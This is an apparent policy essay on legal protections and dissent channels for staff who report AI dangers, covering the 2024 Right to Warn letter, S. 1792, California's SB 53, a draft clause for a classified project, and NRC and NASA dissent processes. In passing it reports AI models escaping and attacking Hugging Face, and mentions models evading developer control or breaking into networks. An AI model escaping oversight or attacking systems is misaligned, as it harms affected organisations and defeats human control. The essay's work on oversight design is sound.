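Few statistics on intelligence agencies are public. The inspector general of the Intelligence Community must send the intelligence committees and the Director of National Intelligence a yearly report on the panels' findings and the agencies' responses, but the law does not require the report to be published.

In 2018 the Daily Beast described an unpublished review by the Intelligence Community inspector general's office that covered 190 reprisal complaints at six intelligence agencies. The agencies had found in the employee's favour in only one case, which took 742 days. The review predates the present statute on external panels, so it isn't evidence of how well those panels work.

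It also does not prove that the other 189 employees suffered reprisals. Reprisal complaints often fail elsewhere in government too, because some people complain about ordinary management decisions and others have good cases but cannot prove motive. Still, a success rate of about half of one percent is hard to explain by weak complaints alone, especially when the investigators worked for the accused agencies. An employee deciding whether to speak up would also notice the delay, which is not unique to intelligence agencies. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, found in 2015 that the Defense Department inspector general's military reprisal investigations had taken 526 days on average, almost three times the department's limit of 180.

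## Writing a right to report AI dangers: the 2024 letter and the bills that followed

Federal laws against reprisal mostly cover people who work for the government or under its contracts, so in 2024 most employees of private AI companies could not rely on them. *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*, by the legal research group LawAI, explained that federal law protects other private employees only in particular industries or for particular subjects, such as railway and food safety. California, home to most of the leading developers, protected workers who reported a breach of the law, but a model can be dangerous even if no one has broken the law. A dispute over how OpenAI treated departing staff drew attention to this gap and led to several bills. Anyone drafting protection for a government-run AI project would probably start from the wording of those bills.

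### OpenAI's exit agreements and the letter

Daniel Kokotajlo resigned from OpenAI in April 2024 after two years on its governance and safety teams. The company had been pressing departing employees to promise never to criticise it or reveal the promise. Anyone who refused risked losing vested equity, a stake in the company they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused. According to AIWI's *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*, a case study by a nonprofit that supports AI whistleblowers, the equity he risked was about 85 percent of his family's net worth, and news outlets estimated the equity's value at $1.7 million to $2 million.

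The news site Vox reported on the agreements on May 17. The next day Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company would not cancel anyone's vested equity. He said he had not known about the clause, but Vox reported that senior leaders, including Altman, had approved it. OpenAI then promised to drop the clause and release most former employees from it. More than 500 people may have signed the agreements.

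On June 4, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven came from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind. Six signed anonymously, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. The AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter. The signers argued that ordinary whistleblower laws did not help them because those laws deal with illegal activity, and many of the risks that worried them were still unregulated. They asked companies to commit to four principles:

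1. A company will not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, and will not retaliate for such criticism by withholding vested economic benefits.
2. It will provide a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with its board, with regulators and with an independent organisation that has relevant expertise.
3. It will support a culture of open criticism and let staff raise concerns with the same bodies and the public, as long as they protect trade secrets.
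4. It will not retaliate against staff who publicly share confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

In the last principle, the signers accepted that once an adequate anonymous process exists, staff should use it first, but they wanted staff to remain free to go public until then.

The companies adopted parts of what the 2024 letter asked for. OpenAI already had an anonymous hotline, and it published its policy on raising concerns in October 2024. AIWI reported that in a January 2026 index of company safety practices, only Anthropic received full marks for stating that its agreements cannot prevent whistleblowing about safety. Meta and xAI scored zero because they had disclosed no such protection. Companies can also withdraw voluntary promises, which is one reason the signers' supporters turned to Congress.

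### What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act would do

In May 2025 three Republican and three Democratic senators, led by Chuck Grassley of Iowa, introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (S. 1792). The bill would bar employers from dismissing, demoting, threatening, blacklisting or otherwise punishing current and former employees and independent contractors for reporting an "AI security vulnerability" or an "AI violation".

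An AI security vulnerability is a security failure that could let a person or foreign entity acquire a state-of-the-art AI system "by theft or other means". An employee who reports weak protection of a model's weights would not have to show that a theft would endanger anyone. But the definition covers spying more clearly than it covers a model escaping by itself. Nobody stole the OpenAI models that escaped and attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, so an employee who had foreseen only the escape might have needed to report it as an AI violation instead.

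That term covers any breach of federal law connected with the development, deployment or use of AI. It also covers "any failure to appropriately respond to a substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. Bullock and Arnold (2025), in *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*, considered this second part the bill's most important feature because the law often lags far behind a new technology.

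The wording refers to the failure to respond to a danger, not to the danger itself. If an evaluator told a congressional committee about an alarming result before her managers had decided what to do, her employer could argue that she had reported a danger but no violation. The evaluator whose managers have postponed a required test until after Thursday's review is in a better position, since she could reasonably call the postponement a failure to respond.

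Under the bill, employees could report to a regulator, a law enforcement agency, the attorney general, or any member or committee of Congress. They could also tell a supervisor or a colleague with the authority to investigate or fix the problem. Bullock and Arnold noted that the bill would not protect disclosures to journalists or watchdog groups.

An employee who suffered a reprisal would complain to the Labor Department under procedures borrowed from an aviation safety law. The burdens of proof would be the same as in a civil servant's reprisal case. If the department did not issue a final decision within 180 days, she could sue in federal court and ask for a jury. An employee who won would get her job back, twice her lost pay with interest, and compensation, including her legal costs.

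The bill gives an employee up to six years to sue, or three from when she learned the relevant facts, but she must first complain to the Labor Department, and the aviation law gives her only 90 days to do that. Unless Congress makes clear which deadline governs, an employee who relies on the longer one could lose her case before anyone considers its merits.

The bill also bars contracts from waiving these rights or forcing an employee into arbitration first. Under the bill, an agreement like OpenAI's could not have stopped Kokotajlo from taking a qualifying concern to Congress, but it could still have restricted his public criticism, which the bill does not protect.

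### The defence amendment, the House draft and California's law

In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons of Delaware proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. In *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) considered the amendment the proposal's best chance of a vote, because Congress treats the defence bill as one it must pass. They also wrote that the amendment extends the protections to contractors, although S. 1792 already covers independent contractors.

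The same month, Representatives Jay Obernolte of California and Lori Trahan of Massachusetts released a discussion draft of *The Great American AI Act* (2026). It copies the Senate bill's remedies, procedure and ban on waivers but limits an "AI violation" to a breach of federal law, with no separate category for security vulnerabilities. It covers reports of danger only indirectly, by also protecting lawful disclosures under the parts of the Whistleblower Protection Act that let civil servants report danger. Those parts are about federal employees, so a company could argue that the reference gives its own staff no added protection.

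California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, is already in force. It protects frontier developers' employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report a breach of SB 53's rules, or a specific and substantial danger resulting from a "catastrophic risk". The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve something on the law's list, such as expert help with a biological weapon, a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or a model that evades its developer's control.

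SB 53 adopts part of the letter's second principle by requiring large developers to run an anonymous internal reporting channel and to update the person who reported at least monthly. But Winshell (2025), in the San Francisco Public Press article *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reported that late amendments had narrowed who was eligible for protection and weakened safeguards.

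| Text | Who is protected | What they may report | Outside recipients | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S. 1792 | Employees and independent contractors, current and former | Breach of federal law; failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger; security vulnerability | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress | Not law; lapses in early January 2027 unless Congress passes it |
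| Defence-bill amendment | Much the same | Much the same | Much the same | Depends on the final defence bill |
| Great American AI Act | Employees and independent contractors, current and former | Breach of federal law; possibly danger, by cross-reference | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress | Discussion draft; its sponsors have turned one part into a separate bill |
| SB 53 | Employees who handle critical safety risks | Breach of SB 53; danger from a catastrophic risk | California's attorney general, federal authorities | In force since January 2026 |

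The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* reports that 22 groups wrote in support of S. 1792 to the chairman of the Senate's health and labour committee, which has jurisdiction over the bill. In April 2026, almost a year after the bill was introduced, congress.wiki still listed no further progress.

Senators try to pass many proposals by attaching them to the defence bill. The Congressional Record for June 23 alone lists more than a hundred amendments that the Senate "ordered to lie on the table", meaning senators had filed them but nobody had yet called them up for debate. The two chambers usually settle the final text in December.

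The House sponsors went ahead with a narrower bill on audits and transparency, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Trahan has since revised. By December 4 it was one of three leading proposals on frontier AI. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that none of the three would override stronger state laws. This improves SB 53's prospects, because the June draft would have suspended state laws on model development for three years. The *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Tech Policy Press, 2026) counted California's frontier safety law among the laws that draft would have covered.

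### Whether the bills would work inside a classified project

The drafters had private companies in mind, and S. 1792 probably would not cover a federal agency. The bill defines an employer as a "person" engaged in commerce, or in an activity affecting it, who pays someone for work. Courts presume that "person" does not include the federal government, as the Supreme Court did in *Return Mail v. Postal Service* in 2019. Congress must also clearly waive the government's immunity before an employee can sue it for damages, and the bill contains no such waiver. The House draft is even more likely to exclude federal agencies, because it adopts the definition of "person" in the first section of the United States Code, which lists companies and individuals but no government agencies.

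A company on a classified contract would be an employer under either text. That would help a contractor's employee on intelligence work, who can't go to court under the present reprisal laws. But officials who don't employ her hold much of the power in a classified project. If one of them suspended her clearance, *Egan* would still be an obstacle to challenging the suspension, because neither text mentions clearances. A court might order the company to reinstate her, but without a clearance she still couldn't enter the building where she worked.

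Both texts protect only a "lawful" act, and neither has its own rule for classified information. Secrecy rules would therefore limit an employee's right to tell "any Member of Congress" to members with the necessary access. A regulator may have no one on the project's access list. The House draft's cross-reference to the civil service provisions could help a little, because they distinguish between classified and unclassified reports, but it's unclear how a court would apply them to a company's staff.

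An inspector general is the most obvious recipient for a classified report, but neither text names one. An employee could argue that inspectors general's offices are law enforcement agencies, since many employ criminal investigators. The company could reply that the existing contractor laws list inspectors general by name and that Congress would have done the same here if it had meant to include them. Adding the words "inspector general" to the text would remove the doubt.

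SB 53 fits a government-run project even less well. A state cannot regulate a federal agency without the consent of Congress, and California's newer employment laws may not cover even a contractor's staff at a long-established federal base. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk also excludes the "lawful activity of the federal government", as does the *FRONTIER Act*. If Congress used that definition for a government project, the project could treat its most dangerous work as exempt as long as the work was lawful.

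### What is left of the letter when there is no equity

The letter's first principle only partly applies to government employees. A civil servant has no shares that her employer could cancel, and she usually has no severance deal to negotiate. She can lose her federal pension, but only if she is convicted of certain serious offences, most of them related to national security. The government's equivalent of OpenAI's threat to Kokotajlo is the power to end her access to classified work. This may frighten her more, because it could disqualify her from similar jobs with other employers, which OpenAI could not do to someone whose shares it took.

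Companies can still use equity to put pressure on contractors' employees. Sayidali and colleagues pointed out that staff at private AI companies often depend on company-organised sales to cash in their shares, which gives the company leverage over them even without an exit agreement. They thought it unclear whether the federal bills cover the cancellation of equity, and proposed a sentence expressly forbidding it as a reprisal. A government project that relies on such companies should include this sentence in its contracts.

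A government project could in principle adopt the letter's anonymous reporting, but anonymity would be hard to provide. If only a dozen people have seen a test result, a manager can often work out who reported it from the result alone, and access logs may show who opened the file that week. The project can hide the reporter's name from the people she criticises, but it should not promise her "verifiable" anonymity. Reports would also have to go to officials outside the project's management instead of the company board named in the letter, and the independent experts would need security clearances.

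A government project can still meet the letter's demand for open criticism internally, where colleagues with the same access can argue freely. The right to address the public conflicts with secrecy law, as does the promise not to punish someone who reveals confidential information after other processes fail. But the signers were willing to use an adequate confidential channel first, so a government that wants to prevent leaks has a practical reason to build one.

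### How serious a danger must be

The reporting threshold determines whether an employee can speak before harm occurs. Lawmakers have tried three main thresholds: a breach of law, a catastrophic risk, and a substantial and specific danger.

Protecting only reports of lawbreaking is the easiest standard to apply, but it misses dangers that nobody has yet regulated. LawAI imagined a company that releases a model after its own tests show that the model could help someone make a biological weapon. If no rule prohibited the release, California's general whistleblower law would not protect an employee who reported it. The standard works better in a government project that issues its danger thresholds as regulations, but it still covers only dangers that someone foresaw in time to regulate.

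SB 53's catastrophe test protects companies from complaints about minor faults, but it also requires an employee to estimate casualties or costs that no one can calculate reliably. Bullock and Arnold described a model that could plan cyberattacks causing tens of millions of dollars in damage and crippling critical infrastructure. That dollar figure is far below the test's $1 billion minimum. LawAI, discussing an early draft that set the minimum at 100 people, gave the example of a model that helps terrorists build conventional explosives. Such explosives might kill hundreds of people, but they are not on SB 53's list of weapons, and the final law kept a list of qualifying harms.

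The "substantial and specific danger" test is broader and has a long history in federal employment law. Sayidali and colleagues argued that courts have not read it to require a catastrophe before an employee may speak. But judges consider how likely and imminent the harm is, and Bullock and Arnold expected that reports of "highly speculative future harms" would probably go unprotected. This is a serious problem for AI evaluators, who may find a worrying ability without knowing whether anything will trigger it, and may need to report that uncertainty itself.

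Supporters of the test can reply that an employee needs only a reasonable belief, and that without some limit the law would protect any vague fear about AI. Companies also worry that an employee could use a loose standard to justify taking trade secrets to a competitor. This is less of a concern in a classified project, where every permitted recipient has a clearance, so a mistaken report takes up their time but does not make the secret public.

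A law could protect reports of certain facts directly, which would limit its scope without requiring a forecast of harm. An evaluator can't prove that a model will cause a disaster, but she can show that a test result crossed a written threshold or that nobody ran a required follow-up. The danger test would then apply only to problems that the rules had not anticipated.

### Agreements that still deter, and testers without pay

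A ban on waivers helps an employee whose employer tries to enforce an agreement against her after she has spoken. Bullock and Arnold therefore thought it would be valuable to state clearly that such agreements are unenforceable. Sayidali and colleagues replied that this protection may come too late. They cited a March 2026 finding by the Government Accountability Office that broad nondisclosure agreements discourage reports even when a court would not enforce them, because employees do not know they are unenforceable.

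Their solution comes from financial regulation. Under Rule 21F-17, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) can penalise a company for imposing an agreement that impedes reports to the commission, whether or not anyone stays silent because of it. One case in fiscal year 2024 led to an $18 million penalty. Copying the rule's wording would not be enough, because the SEC has staff who look for such agreements and S. 1792 does not give the Labor Department a similar job.

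A classified project cannot abolish secrecy agreements, and much of what they forbid is a crime. This makes the problem worse, because an employee has good reason to take the threats seriously. The agreement should therefore state how and to whom she may report dangers, in words she can understand without a lawyer.

Sayidali and colleagues also objected that the federal bills protect only people a company pays. Outside researchers and invited testers can find serious flaws, but the company can close their accounts if it dislikes the results. Still, testers sometimes break the rules, and a developer needs to be able to cut them off. This problem is easier to resolve in a classified project, where every tester, paid or not, must appear on an access list. The law can protect everyone on the list and require the project to justify a removal that follows a report.

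### A model clause for a classified project

A clause that deals with these problems could read as follows:

> (a) No agency, official, contractor or other person may take, threaten, request or recommend an adverse action against anyone for giving protected information to an authorised recipient.
>
> (b) The clause protects anyone, paid or unpaid, who has or has had authorised access to the project.
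>
> (c) It protects information that the person reasonably believes shows:
> (1) a breach of a law, a regulation or the project's written safety rules;
> (2) a test result that meets a danger threshold in those rules, or a failure to run a test that they require;
> (3) a false or misleading statement about safety to anyone who must approve the work; or
> (4) a substantial and specific danger to public health, public safety or national security. The danger may be uncertain or distant if the person can identify what the system might do and what harm could follow.
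>
> (d) Authorised recipients are the person's supervisors, any inspector general with authority over the project, the members and cleared staff of the congressional committees that oversee it, and its cleared external reviewers. Each has a need to know what the report contains.
>
> (e) A report to an authorised recipient through an approved secure channel is lawful, whatever the classification of its contents.
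>
> (f) "Adverse action" includes loss of a clearance, of access to a compartment or system, or of vested pay or equity.
>
> (g) No agreement may limit these rights. Every secrecy agreement for the project must state them, and nobody may ask a person to sign one that does not.
>
> (h) The person may bring a claim in federal court within three years. If the report contributed to the adverse action, the agency or contractor must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted anyway. If a contractor acted on an official's order, the agency is liable. The court may award lost pay and damages even if the agency continues to withhold a clearance.

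Paragraph (a) names agencies and officials because "employer" would leave most of them out. The phrase "request or recommend" covers an official who asks a company to remove someone and then denies having made the decision. The word "because" limits the clause to retaliation, so an employee who made a report could still be dismissed for unrelated misconduct.

Paragraph (b) bases protection on access rather than employment, so it covers unpaid testers, advisers and people on loan from other laboratories. The phrase "has or has had" extends that protection to former staff, who may feel free to speak only after leaving.

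The words "reasonably believes" in paragraph (c) protect an honest mistake but not an invented charge. The reference to written safety rules avoids any argument over whether an internal plan counts as law. Item (2) covers the evaluator on Tuesday evening because she has a result above the threshold, even if it later turns out to be a software fault. She can report it before her managers have had a chance to respond badly. Item (3) would apply if Thursday's slides described the test as "ongoing" when nobody had started it. Item (4) keeps the familiar federal phrase so that judges can draw on earlier cases, but stops them from rejecting a warning merely because the harm is uncertain or some way off. Its final condition still excludes a general feeling that AI is dangerous.

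Paragraph (d) settles the status of inspectors general. Its second sentence prevents a manager from blocking a report by deciding that the recipient has no need to know. The executive branch would probably object, as it has objected to outside review of security clearances. A weaker version could let the agency head object to a particular recipient, in writing and within a day, as long as another recipient on the list received the report immediately.

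Paragraph (e) is necessary because protecting a "lawful" report does little if reporting might itself be a crime. The approved channel addresses the government's legitimate fear that an employee would send model weights or attack instructions by ordinary email. The project would have to ensure that this channel existed and that staff could use it without asking the managers they were reporting.

The definition in paragraph (f) covers the punishments that matter most in secret work, including quietly removing a researcher's access to a model. It mentions equity to protect contractors' staff. Paragraph (g) follows the SEC's approach by making an unlawful agreement a violation as soon as someone presents it for signature.

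Paragraph (h) takes its three-year deadline from the existing contractor laws to avoid the conflict in S. 1792. It also lets a company obey an urgent security order without having to pay for an official's retaliation. Its last sentence adopts the compromise on clearances, under which a court can award money but not restore access. That sentence most clearly needs an act of Congress, but an agency could write much of the rest into its regulations and contracts before the project began.

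## Setting up a process for technical disagreement, with its own reporting line

The model clause would let the evaluator sue if her managers punished her. But people who understand the test would still have to read the logs and run it again to find out whether the AI model can break into a defended network or whether a software fault produced the result.

In most safety warnings, as in the evaluator's, competent people read the same evidence differently, and nobody has broken a rule or hidden anything. Inspectors general are good at establishing who did what and whether the rules allowed it. If they found that her managers had acted honestly, they might close her complaint even if the managers were wrong about the model.

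In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) distinguished two kinds of dissent channel. A reporting channel makes leaders aware of an objection and requires little else of them, while a resolution channel requires them to examine the objection and try to settle it. She recommended a resolution channel for a government AI project because the most consequential disputes are likely to be technical ones about unsafe models. Her main example was the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects civilian reactors in the United States. The NRC has one procedure for objecting to a decision before the agency makes it and another for challenging it afterwards.

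### Refusing to sign a draft

The NRC's non-concurrence process applies while staff are signing off on a draft document, such as a safety evaluation. The NRC (2020) rules let an employee formally refuse to agree if she wrote the document, contributed to it or is assigned to review it. She normally has to discuss the problem with her supervisor first. She then has about five business days to submit a form giving her reasons, the possible effect on the agency's work and her proposed alternative. Her supervisor adds comments, a coordinator collects the response, and a senior manager one level above the person signing the document reviews the result.

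The agency can issue the document over the employee's objection, but it normally has to finish the process first, even if that makes the document late. Managers are supposed to extend the schedule when a proper answer needs more time, and they may not hold the objector responsible for the delay. The form stays on file with the final document, so anyone investigating an accident years later can find out who disagreed and why.

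Contractors cannot use this process. If a government-run AI project copied that restriction, company employees who test the models would have no formal way to object until officials had made their decision.

### Challenging a decision already made

Once the agency has taken an official position, an employee or contractor can file a differing professional opinion, a formal written objection that the agency must review and answer. The NRC (2023) set a target for each step:

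| Step | What happens | Target in business days |
|---|---|---|
| Screening | A programme manager checks that the objection concerns an official position and does not repeat an old case | 10 |
| Rapid resolution | The objector and the decision-maker try to agree, in which case she withdraws the objection | 10 |
| Choice of panel | The agency appoints, as a rule, three experts | 10 |
| Panel report | The experts investigate and make recommendations | 75 |
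| Decision | A senior official accepts or rejects the objection and gives reasons | 30 |
| Appeal | An employee has 15 days to appeal to the agency's top manager or, in some cases, its commissioners | 77 to decide |

The first five steps add up to 135 business days. With an appeal, the whole process could take 227, or nearly eleven months.

Several rules protect the objector from a biased review. She can nominate people for the panel, and one of them should be chosen. The chair cannot be her supervisor or her supervisor's boss, and as far as possible the panel excludes anyone who helped to form the disputed position. The panel must also write a short summary of the issues and send it to her for agreement, which makes it harder for the panel to replace her question with an easier one.

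A nervous employee can file through a surrogate, a manager who submits the objection for her and carries messages between her and the panel. Only the surrogate has to know who she is, though the NRC warns that it cannot always protect her identity. The NRC does not accept fully anonymous submissions under this process.

The design is weakest at the decision stage. The panel's recommendations are not binding, and the official who accepts or rejects them normally heads the office that issued the disputed document. Employees can appeal the decision, but contractors cannot.

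Filing an objection also does not stop the activity in question. In 2013 Michael Peck, a former NRC inspector at the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant in California, filed a differing professional opinion about earthquake faults near the site. He argued that the reactors should shut down until the owner showed they could withstand the shaking. The NRC rejected his view and then, in September 2014, his appeal. Its experts may have been right about the faults, but the reactors ran throughout the review.

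### The faster process of 2026

In March 2026 the NRC cut its target times for handling staff dissent. Non-concurrences had taken 59 business days, according to Nuclear News' *NRC rolls out changes to Differing Views Program* (2026), and the agency now aims to finish them in 11 to 15. The target for differing professional opinions fell from 135 business days, which the agency had not always met, to 11 to 21. Reviewers will work on a case full-time rather than alongside other duties. A new screening tool will rank objections by their importance to safety so that serious ones get more resources.

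Mike King, the NRC's executive director for operations, told Nuclear News that staff use the two routes about ten times a year or less, out of thousands of decisions, and that many of the disputes are not very significant for safety. "We don't want to spend years resolving an issue if it's not that important," he said. Congress had already told the agency, in the 2024 ADVANCE Act, to keep any delay proportionate to the objection's safety significance.

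Lutz and Cole (2025), in *Improving Nuclear Regulatory Commission Organizational Culture*, summarised a workshop of former NRC commissioners, managers and staff for the Nuclear Innovation Alliance, a group that wants the country to build new reactors. The participants valued the NRC's process for technical disagreement, and one former branch chief recalled that many significant concerns might otherwise have gone unaddressed. But they said that cases sometimes lasted years, that the agency had given trivial and serious objections equal weight, and that some objectors only wanted their view on the record.

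Speed also helps the objector. A correct answer after 135 business days is of little use if the agency has been acting on the wrong one, and an AI project could train a new model in that time. But the NRC has tried the faster process only twice, both times on non-concurrences, which took 7.5 business days on average. Those trials are little evidence of whether three experts can investigate a complicated differing opinion in 21 business days.

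Ranking objections by significance is riskier than setting deadlines, because the significance of a problem is often what is in dispute. Whoever ranks an objection has to estimate how much harm could follow if the objector is right, before anyone has examined her evidence. If the agency already believes that the problem is minor, it may review the objection less carefully. The NRC's 2023 rules warned against a "schedule-driven process" that fails to recognise how significant or complex an issue is.

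The NRC is also under pressure to approve reactors faster. Officials from the Energy Department, which promotes nuclear power, now sit on a board that steers the commission's reforms, according to E&E News' *How the NRC lost its independence*. Staff have objected to screening in other parts of the agency's work, and an NRC staff paper on inspections mentions one such non-concurrence. The public cannot read the attachment containing the objection and the agency's answer, and in a classified project every such exchange would be secret.

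An AI project could rank objections to decide how quickly reviewers start and how many work on each case, while still answering every objection in writing. The NRC's 2023 form asks the objector to rate the issue's urgency, significance and complexity as high, medium or low. The project could ask for the same ratings and have someone outside the programme decide when the objector's rating is higher than the screener's.

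It is hard to know whether ten cases a year means that informal discussion settles nearly everything, as the NRC intends, or that staff are afraid to file. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *The Nuclear Regulatory Commission and Safety Culture* cited surveys in which only 15 percent of the agency's staff said they would be willing to use the differing opinion process for a safety concern. *NRC's Reprisal Study Reveals Safety Agency Has a Chilled Work Environment* (Lochbaum 2018), by a critic who worked for the same group, reported that 68 percent of staff said in 2015 that they could raise any concern without fear of retaliation.

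Lochbaum also obtained an unredacted page from an internal NRC study, which showed that everyone who had filed a differing opinion and answered a 2016 survey reported negative consequences. He acknowledged that "everyone" could have been one person. The NRC told Utility Dive that its study had found opportunities to improve the environment for raising issues. These figures are about a decade old, but they are a reason not to treat a low number of cases as proof that staff are content.

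### The Energy Department and the State Department

The Energy Department's *Differing Professional Opinions for Technical Issues Involving Environment, Safety and Health* (2011) created a similar process for technical concerns that staff could not resolve through routine channels. The order also set requirements for contractors, including those that run the national laboratories.

The department may now be dropping this process. Fermilab, a physics laboratory near Chicago, lists the department's orders that apply under its contract. The list shows this order as removed on August 18, 2026, with no obvious replacement, although a separate programme for employee concerns remains. The same month, the department revised or cancelled about 58 directives to reduce the burden on its laboratories, according to ExchangeMonitor's *Rebranded DOE initiative meant to review operation at national labs*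 (2026). The department may have moved the process into another order. But if an agency can drop a dissent process from a contract during a routine revision of its directives, an AI project should put its own process in a regulation or a statute.

The State Department's Dissent Channel, which dates from 1971, is for disagreements over foreign policy. It is open to the department's American employees but not to contractors. Messages go to the secretary of state's policy planning staff, who circulate them to senior officials. The staff usually reply within 30 to 60 working days, but no panel investigates whether the dissenters are right.

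Twenty-three diplomats at the US embassy in Kabul used the channel on July 13, 2021, to send a cable warning that the Afghan government could collapse soon after American troops left. Antony Blinken, the secretary of state, later said that he had read the cable and replied. Kabul fell on August 15, well before 60 working days had passed. The warning had reached the secretary of state, but the diplomats could not make anyone test their forecast against the more optimistic ones. An AI project could use a channel like this for policy questions, such as whether to keep racing a rival country, but it would not help two teams who disagree about a test result.

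All three agencies forbid reprisals against people who use these channels, but an agency's own rule is weaker than a law. Hastings-Woodhouse noted that the Office of Special Counsel has described statutory whistleblower protection for using a dissent channel as "untested." Protection probably depends on the content of the objection. An employee who describes a substantial and specific danger can argue that the law protects her, whatever form she used. Someone who argues only that an analysis is too weak to support its conclusion may have no claim. An objector at the NRC may also be able to file a complaint under a separate nuclear whistleblower law, which an AI evaluator could not use.

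An AI project could close much of this gap by adding the review panel and the surrogate to the model clause's list of authorised recipients. It should also not copy the NRC's exclusion of certain staff in "policy-determining" or "policy-advocating" jobs, which leaves the same gap as the exception in the Whistleblower Protection Act.

### What happened to the Columbia engineers

Even a good process depends on people willing to start it and reviewers who do not work for the manager being challenged. NASA learned this from the loss of the space shuttle Columbia.

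About 82 seconds after Columbia launched on January 16, 2003, a piece of insulating foam broke off its fuel tank and hit the left wing. Engineers saw the impact on film the next day but could not tell how much damage it had done. They wanted the Defense Department to photograph the wing in orbit. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board, which reported that August, found that staff had made three separate requests for pictures, none of which succeeded.

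On January 21 Rodney Rocha, a NASA engineer who helped lead the team assessing the impact, emailed a manager in the engineering office to ask whether they could "petition (beg)" for outside help. The next day Linda Ham, who chaired the mission's management team, tried to find out who had a formal requirement for the pictures. She found nobody and cancelled a request that was already under way. Rocha wrote an angry message calling the refusal wrong and close to irresponsible. He showed it to a colleague but never sent it to the managers, because he did not want to go over his superiors' heads. Columbia broke apart during re-entry on February 1, killing all seven astronauts.

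Foam had hit shuttles on many earlier flights, and the managers had come to treat the damage as something to repair after landing. They were not concealing a danger they believed in. The investigators found that this view of foam had reversed the burden of proof. The engineers had to show that the wing was unsafe, without the pictures that could have shown it, when the managers should have had to show that it was safe. If NASA had ranked objections by significance in January 2003, using the shuttle programme's view of foam, it would probably have put Rocha's near the bottom.

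The pictures could have made a rescue possible. The board concluded that sending another shuttle, Atlantis, to rescue the crew would have been difficult but feasible if managers had learned of the damage early in the flight.

NASA also had safety staff whose job was to challenge such decisions. They attended the meetings but contributed little. The board noted that the shuttle programme provided much of their funding, so the managers they were supposed to check also controlled their resources.

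### Engineers with their own chain of command

To give engineers a separate source of power, the board recommended an independent technical authority that would control the shuttle's technical requirements and decide on every waiver, meaning permission to fly without meeting a requirement. Headquarters would fund the authority directly, and it would have no responsibility for cost or schedule.

NASA set up such an authority in 2005 and the following year moved much of its daily work to the agency's field centres. It now has three branches, for engineering, safety and health. A programme manager controls the budget and timetable but cannot waive a technical requirement alone. The engineers who decide on waivers have their own funding and report through their own superiors. If the two sides disagree, either can raise a formal dissent. They then present the facts together to the next level of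 management, and the dispute can go as high as NASA's administrator.

This shifts the burden of persuasion from someone in Rocha's position to the programme manager. Rocha had to find a manager willing to adopt his request. A technical authority can withhold its agreement, and the programme manager must then either satisfy it or escalate the disagreement.

The arrangement had an early test in 2006, before the shuttle Discovery's second flight since the disaster. NASA's chief engineer and its head of safety both voted against launching because foam could still come off parts of the tank. Michael Griffin, the administrator, overruled them and publicly explained why, so everyone knew who had objected and who had accepted the risk. The two officials did not appeal, since the crew could shelter on the International Space Station if the shuttle was damaged. Discovery returned safely, though that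 does not prove Griffin was right.

The system produced a more cautious decision in 2024. Boeing's Starliner capsule carried two astronauts to the space station in June, but it leaked helium and several thrusters failed on the way. Boeing argued that the capsule could bring them home safely. NASA's engineers could not agree on how the thrusters would behave during the return, and after weeks of reviews the agency decided on August 24 to bring Starliner back empty. It landed safely in September. The astronauts came home the following March in a SpaceX capsule.

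The technical authority may not fully explain that decision, because NASA had other reasons for caution. It had another spacecraft available, and its leaders spoke openly about the Challenger and Columbia disasters. NASA's own investigation, released in February 2026, found serious failures of leadership and unprofessional behaviour in disagreements over how to bring the crew home. A formal right to dissent had allowed the argument to continue, but had not made it civil or easy for the people involved.

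The authority's independence is not permanent either. In July 2025, current and former NASA employees published the Voyager Declaration, a letter protesting several of the administration's policies. One complaint was about changes to the technical authority for reasons other than safety.

A government-run AI project could copy the basic arrangement by appointing a chief evaluator with a separate budget, who hires and promotes the testing staff and must sign the safety section of every milestone review. The evaluator who found Tuesday's result would then work for someone with no training deadline. Her boss could refuse to sign slides that described the test as "ongoing", and she might never need to file a dissent.

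Both chains of command would still report to one person at the top. NASA's administrator can overrule the technical authority, as Griffin did, and a project director who believed a rival country was about to win could do the same. A separate chain of command makes such a decision visible to people inside the project but cannot prevent it.

### The 2025 proposal for an AI project

Hastings-Woodhouse proposed a dissent channel that borrows most of its features from the NRC. A panel outside the objector's chain of command would try to resolve the dispute. The objector could be represented by a surrogate and could appeal the decision. Unlike the non-concurrence process, the channel would be open to contractors as well as officials. Hastings-Woodhouse suggested that the project's internal auditors might serve on the panel.

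The auditors would already have clearances, which would save time. But they may not know how to tell a real break-in from a software fault, and they should not later audit a dispute they helped to decide. A better panel might contain one auditor, one evaluator from another team and one technical expert from outside the project. All three would need access to the compartment before a dispute began, because granting access can take longer than the dispute. The NRC keeps a list of experts, called a Tiger Team, to advise on new objections at short notice. A secret project could keep a similar list of people who already have access.

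The surrogate is worth having but will often fail to conceal who raised an objection. The evaluator has already told her managers about the result, so they would recognise the objection as hers. A surrogate would be more useful to a colleague who noticed the same result in a log and had not yet spoken to anyone. The surrogate should not be one of the project's managers, since an employee may be afraid of them too.

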